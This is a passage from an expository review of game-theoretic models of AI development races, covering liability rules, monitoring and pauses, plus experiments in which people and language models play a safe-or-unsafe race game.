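Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping the United States would give up the race. American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly instead. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. After the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its programme and launched a satellite within four months. These cases show that beliefs about a rival can affect how fast a country works. They are weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build more missiles without taking fewer precautions on each one.

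In the model, the loser of the race may also contribute to a disaster, for example through a failed test. The more the overall risk depends on the loser, the less careful both states become, because each controls only part of the danger and has less reason to take precautions, much like the firms that split a fine. If the race is perfectly decisive, the states know nothing about their capabilities, and the other values are the same as in the simulation, the risk is 20% when only the winner's precautions matter and 56% when both states' precautions count equally.

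Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a worse disaster makes states safer on average, or at least no less safe. They draw on research about how governments treat military casualties to suggest that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do. In the model, a democracy is less careful against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, so a state that fears disaster may still take a large risk because its rival fears it less.

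*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a related conclusion about when states deploy risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the technology unless it catches up.

### When racing stops being dominant

A simpler game shows how likely a disaster must be to deter a side from racing. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas on the forum LessWrong considered two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a disaster for both by losing control of the system. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters.

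Suppose winning has a payoff of 100, losing to the rival has a payoff of −100, and a disaster has a payoff of −900 for each side. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a side that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50. The table gives one side's expected payoff for several probabilities of disaster. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back is the better choice.

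| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Only the rival races | Rival must hold back with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | −45 | −140 | never enough |
| 15% | −50 | −135 | −220 | 63% |
| 20% | −100 | −180 | −260 | 44% |
| 50% | −400 | −450 | −500 | 11% |

When the chance of disaster is 5%, racing is dominant. It gives 50 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −45 instead of −140 if the rival races. Both sides would be better off if they both held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, racing alone is worth 0, the same as when both hold back. Above 10%, a side that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, and the game is a stag hunt. Racing remains risk-dominant until the chance of disaster reaches about 18%.

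The threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from a disaster, here 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. It falls to 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good. The harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that expects its rival to hold back isn't in danger of losing.

Even at 50%, however, mutual racing is an equilibrium. If the rival races, the chance of disaster is 50% whether or not a side joins in, so the cancellation effect applies again. Joining gives that side an even chance of winning, rather than certain defeat, if no disaster occurs. This raises its expected payoff from −500 to −450. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium at every probability of disaster below 100%, as maximal recklessness does in Polborn's contest.

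An individual setback would remove this equilibrium once disaster was likely enough. If only the side that lost control of its system took the 900 loss and its rival ended with 0, then at a 20% chance of failure, a side facing an unrestrained rival would expect −80 by holding back and −90 by racing. Holding back would be dominant at any probability above about 18%. The prisoner's dilemma would still end at 10%, because a side that races alone suffers the loss from its own failure under either kind of setback.

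### Two views of the same race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to succeed, and the first to do so gets A while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c.

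Accelerating is dominant when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by 0.3 × 80 = 24 before subtracting c. If c is 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone, compared with 60 if both hold back, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, accelerating alone gives 54, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. In both cases, a country still does better to accelerate if its rival does, because it incurs c either way.

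Despite its title, the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues says that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if both countries believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. Otherwise, it is a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. Ikaxas uses much the same reasoning but argues that the risks are already large enough to make the race a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement is about whether racing while a rival holds back is better or worse than mutual restraint.

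To support the argument, Ikaxas cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who lead AI companies and have each put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. Ikaxas also considers it conservative to say that disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. These two figures only just reach the threshold, so a slightly lower probability or a slightly larger prize would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

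Restraint also means different things in the two models. In Ikaxas's game, nobody builds the system if both sides hold back, so restraint removes the whole danger. In the RAND model, the countries still build AGI, and holding back avoids only the extra danger from haste. If a disaster would lower each country's payoff by 1,000, accelerating would stop being dominant in the example once it added 2.4 percentage points to the risk. The total risk of a race therefore doesn't determine which game the countries are in. With a 20% risk from racing, they are in a prisoner's dilemma if careful development would carry a 19% risk, but in a stag hunt if it would carry only 5%.

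Other analysts start with different payoffs. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China choose to sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that moving fast is not clearly in a developer's own interest, even if everyone involved calls the situation a race.

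### Objections to the stag hunt

Ikaxas was responding in part to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and keep them for retaliation. If building a superintelligence amounts to using it, a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". In Ikaxas's game, however, the risk of being destroyed by its own system can deter a builder even without the threat of retaliation. Ash's figure is too high unless the gain from winning is at least as large as the loss from disaster.

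A commenter on the post suggested that the benefit of winning might outweigh the harm of a disaster, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values and a leader might hope to escape ageing and death. If the benefit of winning were twice the harm of a disaster, racing would remain the dominant strategy up to a 67% chance of disaster. Ikaxas replied that most government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, but allowed that the heads of AI companies might. A chief executive may therefore see the game differently from the government that regulates the company.

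The same commenter argued that losing might not be so bad, because a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser completely, and if the two sides shared many values, most of the loser's values would probably still shape the future. Making losing less bad doesn't change the threshold between the two games unless it also changes the value of winning. But if the loser lost only 50 in the example, both sides would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint whenever the chance of disaster was below about 2.7%. They would then have no dilemma to escape, although people outside the race might see it differently.

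Ikaxas also considered a case where the loser finishes its system too, the two systems fail independently, and either failure ruins both sides. Joining a race now adds to the danger, so the risk of disaster no longer cancels out when a side decides whether to race. With the original payoffs, holding back becomes dominant once each system has more than about an 11% chance of failing, and the game is a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%.

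Emery-Xu and colleagues found the opposite effect when they let the loser influence the risk. They divided a fixed amount of influence between two states, so the loser's share came out of the winner's. Each state's precautions then mattered less, which can discourage restraint. The loser's ability to cause a disaster can instead encourage restraint if it comes from a second, independent system, because that system adds a new danger that its builder can avoid by not building it.

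### Confidence in a rival's restraint

Aschenbrenner, whom Ikaxas also answers, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because a country only months behind might never catch up. The harm from losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make cooperation harder to achieve. If that harm is 500 instead of 100 and the chance of disaster is 20%, a side needs to be more than 71% confident that its rival will hold back, compared with 44%. A treaty can therefore fail even if both sides want it and each would comply as long as the other did.

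The sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Alder puts the chance of disaster at 5% and Birch puts it at 20%, and each knows the other's view. With the original payoffs, Alder will race whatever Birch does. Birch would rather nobody raced, but it expects −180 from racing and −260 from staying out, so it races too. Preventing the race would require changing Alder's estimate. Convincing Birch that the danger is even greater would not help, because Birch already wants both sides to stop.

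Abraham and colleagues agree with Ikaxas that, in a stag hunt, each side needs a way to check that its rivals are holding back. These checks may also reveal how capable each side is. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this could be dangerous in a decisive race if the agreement later broke down. Inspectors might reduce that danger by confirming that each side is following the agreed precautions without disclosing how close it is to finishing.

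## Adding timing and repeated decisions

In the games so far, each side makes one choice without seeing the other's. Real developers also choose when to release a system, and they can watch a rival and respond. The cancellation effect is strongest if the first release decides the race, and the prospect of a shared disaster may then deter nobody. That prospect can still deter firms if they can see and respond to a rival slowing down.

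### Deploying before a rival

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two states that can each deploy AGI at any time. Economists call this kind of choice a real option, because the holder can invest now or wait. Waiting is usually worth more when the future is uncertain, since the holder may learn something that prevents a bad investment. Competitors have a reason to hurry because a rival might act first, but with enough uncertainty they may all still delay. Tan wanted to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that AGI could cause a catastrophe.

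In the model, the economic value of AGI, V, rises and falls unpredictably. The side that deploys first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets V minus a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise the system fails and each side loses D. More time for safety research raises π. The expected payoffs at the moment of deployment are:

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
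- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose AGI is worth 50, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. Each side would lose 200 in a disaster, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader expects 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −40, so each side would rather lead than follow, by a margin of 30. If each side would lose 400 in a disaster, the leader would expect −50 and the follower −80, so the margin would still be 30.

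A side is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal. The term (1 − π)D is in both, so it drops out and leaves

V = I/[(1 − 2S)π].

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. Above it, a side would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. In the example, the threshold is 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5, and it doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be.

### Deploying at an expected loss

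A side with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires V to exceed [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], or 62.5 in the example. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the suicide region. In this range, each side deploys to avoid being second, even though it expects a loss after accounting for the risk of disaster. Both sides would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. Doubling D to 400 raises the top of the region to 112.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which the race is irrational for the two sides together, without making either of them wait.

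Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so holding back is worth about 0 rather than −40. The harm from a failed strike then counts in full, and with the same numbers a country would strike only if success were worth more than 62.5.

Firms may also release early when a disaster would cost them nothing. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary study, assumes that the harm from an unfinished system falls on society and does not affect the firms' profits. Two firms release sooner than one would, because the first to release gets more of the market. As in Tan's model, the amount of harm makes no difference to them, but here that is simply because they bear none of it. Without a rival, Qi's firm would still ignore the harm, while Tan's would take it into account and wait for V to reach 62.5.

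### When the leader loses more than the follower

The disaster cancels out of Tan's comparison only if the leader and follower face the same probability of disaster and the same loss. If the leader would lose 200 and the follower 150, the leader's additional 50 remains, and the threshold rises to (10 + 0.2 × 50) ÷ 0.8 = 25.

| Leader's additional loss if the system fails | Value of AGI at which the sides deploy |
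|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |
| 400 | 112.5 |

With an individual setback, the leader would lose 200 and the follower nothing. Neither side would deploy below 62.5, and the suicide region would disappear. In this race, developers deploy earlier when both suffer the loss than when only the leader does.

A regulator can create the same difference by making the leader pay for a failure. If the leader must pay P on top of its own loss, the threshold becomes [I + (1 − π)P]/[(1 − 2S)π]. A liability of 200 raises the threshold to 62.5, which closes the suicide region. The leader still acts too early for the two sides taken together, since a disaster would cost them 400 in total. Someone choosing for both sides would wait until V reached 112.5, and the leader would wait that long only if its liability were 400. Tan therefore proposes a double liability rule for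 winner-takes-all races, under which the leader is liable for twice what a disaster costs one side.

The liability has to account for both the leader's own loss and its rival's. The leader already bears its own loss, but in the race that loss no longer influences it, because it expects to suffer the same loss if the rival deploys. Without a rival, a developer would need a liability of only 200 to wait until 112.5.

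The double rule comes from a revised version of the paper. The December 2025 draft had a different formula, under which the necessary liability falls to zero when the winner takes everything. That must be a mistake, because the threshold stays at 12.5 without liability. The revised rule doesn't guarantee the leader an expected profit. At a value of 112.5 and a liability of 400, the leader expects 90 − 40 − 80 − 10 = −40, the same as the follower. The leader deploys at a loss to itself, but no longer at a loss to the two sides together, since a payment to the regulator is not a loss to society. The calculation covers only the two racers. If a disaster would also cost other people 1,000, the liability would have to be 1,400.

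Nobody could collect the money after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Tan therefore proposes that each side post collateral in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system then fails. This doesn't quite fit the formula, which assumes that the leader pays only after a failure. If an uncertified leader is certain to forfeit its collateral, collateral of 80 deters it as much as a 20% chance of paying 400. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral of 2D for a global disaster, and suggests using the rule for severe but survivable failures. A smaller liability still helps, because each 100 of liability raises the threshold by 25.

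### When waiting makes a disaster less likely

Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, with the same chance of failure in both cases. But if one side holds back, the other may feel less hurried and take more care. Suppose this raises the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%. With D = 200, a follower then expects to lose 20 instead of 40, and the threshold rises from 12.5 to (10 + 0.1 × 200) ÷ 0.8 = 37.5. If each side lost 400 in a disaster, it would rise to 62.5. The size of the disaster now affects the threshold again, in proportion to how much safer the rival becomes. If the rival became only one percentage point safer, the threshold would rise only to 15 with D = 200.

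Both sides might also wait, as the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can while they learn how to reduce a shared risk. Safety improves with time in Tan's model, but the indifference condition does not include the gain from both sides waiting. Suppose a year's delay would raise the chance of a safe system to 90% while V stayed at 50. Suppose also that each side has a 50% chance of leading if both try to deploy at once. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

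| Loss to each side in a disaster | Both wait a year | Deploy now while the rival waits | Both try to deploy now | Wait while the rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 | −5 | −20 |
| 200 | −2.5 | −10 | −25 | −40 |
| 400 | −22.5 | −50 | −65 | −80 |

If the rival deploys now, trying to deploy is better than waiting by 15 in every row, which is the cancellation effect. If the rival waits, deploying is better by 2.5 when the loss from a disaster is 100, but worse by 7.5 when it is 200 and by 27.5 when it is 400. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is below 125 and a stag hunt if it is above. As in Ikaxas's game, a shared disaster can deter a side only if that side thinks its rival may wait.

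A rival's deployment also matters less the later it comes. At a value of 20, a side expects −34 if it deploys now and −40 if its rival does. If it discounts future losses by 5% a year and nothing else changes in the meantime, it would rather be second than deploy today if the rival will take more than about 3.3 years. When a disaster means a loss of 400, a delay of 1.6 years is enough, because postponing a larger loss is worth more.

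Beliefs about competence can have the opposite effect. If a side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 78%, deploying first seems to make a disaster less likely. The threshold then falls from 12.5 to 7.5 when D is 200, and to 2.5 when D is 400. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. The more such a side fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to hurry. Each side may believe it is the safer one, although at most one can be right.

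### Smaller disasters as warnings

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, through liability or by dividing the prize. Tan's examples of such a warning shot include a trading program that sets off a financial crash and a system that balances the electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. Many people expect a warning shot to frighten developers into taking more care. It might persuade both sides that D is larger than they had thought, but D has no effect on the preemption threshold. If each side also thinks that it is safer than its rival, the warning makes them deploy sooner. In the numerical example, a follower would need to receive about 44% of the prize to raise the threshold to 112.5.

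The argument covers only what a warning reveals about the size of a disaster, but a warning might also reveal that failure is more likely. If both sides lowered their estimate of π from 80% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, since the leader would be less likely to get the prize. This effect is small, because the threshold would still be far below the 220 at which a side without a rival would stop waiting. A warning could matter more by changing what each side expects its rival to do. In the table above, raising the estimated loss from 100 to 200 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which an agreement to wait a year could hold.

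### Choosing a speed at every moment

Tan's race ends with the first deployment, so there are no later decisions to influence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead models a race with no finish line, in which two firms repeatedly choose speeds between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing).

The state of the race consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. The threshold advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The probability of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may jump when the frontier crosses the threshold and may keep rising as the frontier moves further beyond it. If the firms pause above the threshold,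 the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Until one happens, each unit of a firm's capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

For example, let a unit of capability be what a firm develops in one year of racing, with α = 8%, β = 4%, r = 12% and g = 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 4% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, it grows by 2%. Suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. For two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.02) = 10 times current annual profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.04 + hazard) times that profit.

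| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing in every situation an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 11.1 | no | yes |
| 3% | 10 | 9.1 | yes | yes |
| 5% | 10 | 7.7 | yes | no |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state and is its best option in every state, even those the firms never expect to reach.

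Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), here 2%. Below that level, racing together adds more to the firms' profits than the hazard takes away. The firms prefer to race even though a disaster is certain eventually, so any dilemma is between them and everyone else.

Racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − g)α, here 4%. If a firm that is ahead of its rival and exactly at the safety threshold slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up growth of 4% a year but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above 4%, the firm does better by slowing, even if its rival never slows. If the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

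In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at the threshold's speed once they reach it. If they start somewhat above it, they both pause until it catches up. If they start too far above it, they race, because during a long pause they would lose years of growth and still be exposed to disaster. At a hazard of 3%, they pause only if the threshold will catch up within about 2.1 years; at 5%, the limit is about 4.8 years. The threat of a shared disaster is therefore less effective at stopping a race that is already far beyond what is safe. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

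Even when firms can respond to the whole history of the race, they can't always sustain cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level at the threshold if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) and the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, the second condition requires a total of more than 20%, so with a hazard of 1%, the firms would have to discount profits by more than 19% a year for the proof to apply.

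### Responding to a broken agreement

At a hazard of 3%, both firms prefer pacing to racing, and a threat known as a grim trigger can keep them pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure. If its rival can respond at once, a firm that breaks away gets 9.1 instead of 10. The threat is credible because, at hazards up to 4%, a firm facing a rival that races forever does best to race too. Two profit-seeking firms can therefore keep to a safe speed without a regulator or a contract, if each expects the other to do so.

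However, the rival has to notice that a firm is racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the example, the longest delay that still allows pacing depends on how much the firms gain by cooperating.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
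|---|---|
| 2.1% | about 6 months |
| 2.5% | about 2.8 years |
| 3% | about 6.6 years |
| 4% or more | any delay |

Cooperation is most fragile when the danger is barely large enough to make it worthwhile. Outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Faster safety research would also help. If the threshold advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 2% and 4% to 0.8% and 1.6%, because firms would give up less growth to keep pace with the threshold.

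Cooperation between the firms is not always safe. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs and r plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. This exposes everyone else to a risk that pacing would avoid.

### A rival that will race regardless

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm races if its tied rival is certain to race whatever happens, just as states deploy in Tan's model. Slowing down alone doesn't hold back the frontier, so it doesn't reduce the hazard. At a hazard of 5%, the firm gets 7.7 times its current profit by racing and 5.9 times by moving at the threshold's speed.

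An individual setback would change that decision. Suppose a disaster ended a firm's profits only if that firm was itself above the threshold. A firm at the threshold could then avoid the danger by slowing down, and would get 8.3 instead of 7.7 even if its rival kept racing and came to no harm. If the rival could also be ruined, slowing down would be even better, because the slower firm would be more likely to still be in business to benefit.

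The models differ on whether the rival is certain to race. In Tan's model, a side that holds back can expect its rival to deploy at once, and nothing afterwards can change the result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down leaves its rival alone in the lead, and the rival's speed then determines the danger to both. If the hazard is high enough, the rival also slows down because it wants to survive, and this protects the firm that slowed first.

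This leads to opposite conclusions about larger disasters. An additional loss that falls on both sides never affects Tan's preemption threshold, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. A warning that raised the estimated hazard from 1% to 3% would make pacing possible, and one that raised it to 5% would rule out racing in every situation. Tan also thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In the continuous race, pauses can work without changing the payoffs because the firms already prefer pacing to a race and need only be able to respond to each other.

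Which model fits better depends on how much a single release can settle. Tan assumes that the first AGI gives its owner complete dominance. If a lead instead builds up over months or years, a rival has time to see it and react. The same race could change from one kind to the other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to AGI, since a leader that knows its rival is far behind can wait until V reaches 62.5. Near the end of the race, a trailing developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

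### Stopping for good

This kind of restraint does not require a threat to resume racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop but never restart. Unlike in the same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends as soon as both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further while an equally capable rival stands still. A firm advancing alone would choose to stop there. Its rival knows this, so it can stop first and expect the other to follow at once, and neither has a reason to continue. A higher hazard lowers this limit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limit is 3.5 units of development, and doubling the initial hazard lowers it to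 1.7. Competition still has a downside, because the more advanced firm never stops earlier than a monopolist would and may go further.

The reasoning can fail when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stopped falls behind until its rival finds out, and it remains exposed to a disaster that the rival may cause in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. This equilibrium doesn't exist when the firms see each other's decisions immediately.

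Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version of the model in which two rational firms would prefer to stop immediately, but either firm's rival may be a type that never stops. If each firm thinks its rival is fairly likely to be this type, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, and the cancellation effect returns. If the firms have moderate trust that their rival is rational, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

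Public statements by the heads of two AI companies suggest that they would stop if others did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and a firm that intended to continue might say the same.

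Better monitoring also does not always help firms that only partly trust each other. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it sees its rival stop. Improving detection can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop early. That equilibrium returns only once detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

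## Testing the predictions in experiments

Experimenters have studied races in which each player bears only its own setback, and groups that share a loss but do not race. These experiments don't compare individual and collective setbacks within one race, but they test several of the models' assumptions, such as whether people take more care when their own risk rises, and under what conditions they will pay to prevent a loss that falls on everyone.

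### People in a race with individual setbacks

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose to be safe or unsafe, with the same speed advantage (1.5) and payoffs per round that Han and colleagues use. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Nine rounds of income came to only about 5 to 22 units per player, much less than the prize, so this was a short race.

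Only winners, including those who tied, risked losing their earnings to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same choice in every round, and how often participants were unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
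|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

For players who never vary their choice, safety becomes risk-dominant at a cap of about 66%, so a model of imitation predicts a large shift from unsafe to safe play between caps of 60% and 90%. The main version of Domingos and Han's model, which includes players who copy their rival's last move, predicts 98% unsafe play at 60% and 2% at 90%.

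Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks to matter, and measured it by having participants each choose one of six gambles before the race. Their choices did not predict who would be unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% treatment after participants in the first two treatments did not behave as the original model predicted. People acted unsafely more often at 10% than at either higher cap, and in a simple comparison both differences are statistically significant. This is weak evidence that a larger individual setback makes people safer. The treatments ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants at 10% and 23% of those at 60%. In regressions that control for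 nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are no longer significant.

One reason for the poor fit may be that each participant played only one race, whereas the imitation models describe a population that has had a long time to compare results. Domingos and Han matched the data better by making imitation much noisier. In their best-fitting version, a player copies somebody who earned 50 units more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence. A company planning its research has more at stake and more time to think than somebody playing for a few pounds, but it too may race only once. The exact thresholds in the models are therefore a poor guide to where real developers would change their behaviour.

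### Reacting to a rival

Domingos and Han's other findings are exploratory, because they looked for these patterns after the planned tests had failed. The clearest finding is that the odds of a participant being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe as if the opponent had just been safe. This supports including conditionally safe developers in the models. However, the effect is smaller and just misses statistical significance in the type of regression that Domingos and Han had planned. They also warn against reading the effect as causal, because each move depends on everything both players did before it.

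The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to be unsafe next, but this result is significant in only one version of the analysis, and barely (p = 0.048). When a player had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that players who were further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe moves put players ahead.

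If people do copy unsafe rivals, one careless developer can make others careless even when each bears only its own setback. Penalizing the first offender might then also restrain developers who are not penalized.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, played the same game. They tested two models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The next table gives the rates by risk cap for the five models with published figures.

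| Model | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Google models became safer as their own risk rose, while the OpenAI models hardly responded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 changed the most. It was unsafe in almost every decision at a risk cap of 10% and in almost none at 90%, and its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. At each cap, two identical players would earn more by always making the model's usual choice than by always making the other one, but this does not show that the model worked this out.

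A model can be unsafe about as often as people are and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human figure. But the opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, and it predicted very little about GPT-5.4-nano's next move. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

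A model can also produce a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked for this with 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. This result may not apply to the seven models, but no published check shows that they understood the game.

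Changes in presentation that should not have mattered also affected Qwen's choices. In one test, the experimenters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in several different stories. The story changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. Instructions had an even larger effect on other models. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company using such a model to plan its strategy could get very different advice by rewording the request.

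Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model showed the steady increase that Han and colleagues' short race would suggest. This is weak evidence against that prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk cap, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, limit them to the models and prompts they tested, and note that the game leaves out collective harm.

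### Groups that share a loss

Experiments on collective losses come mostly from research on climate change. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. The players knew this probability from the start.

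| Chance of loss if the target is missed | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

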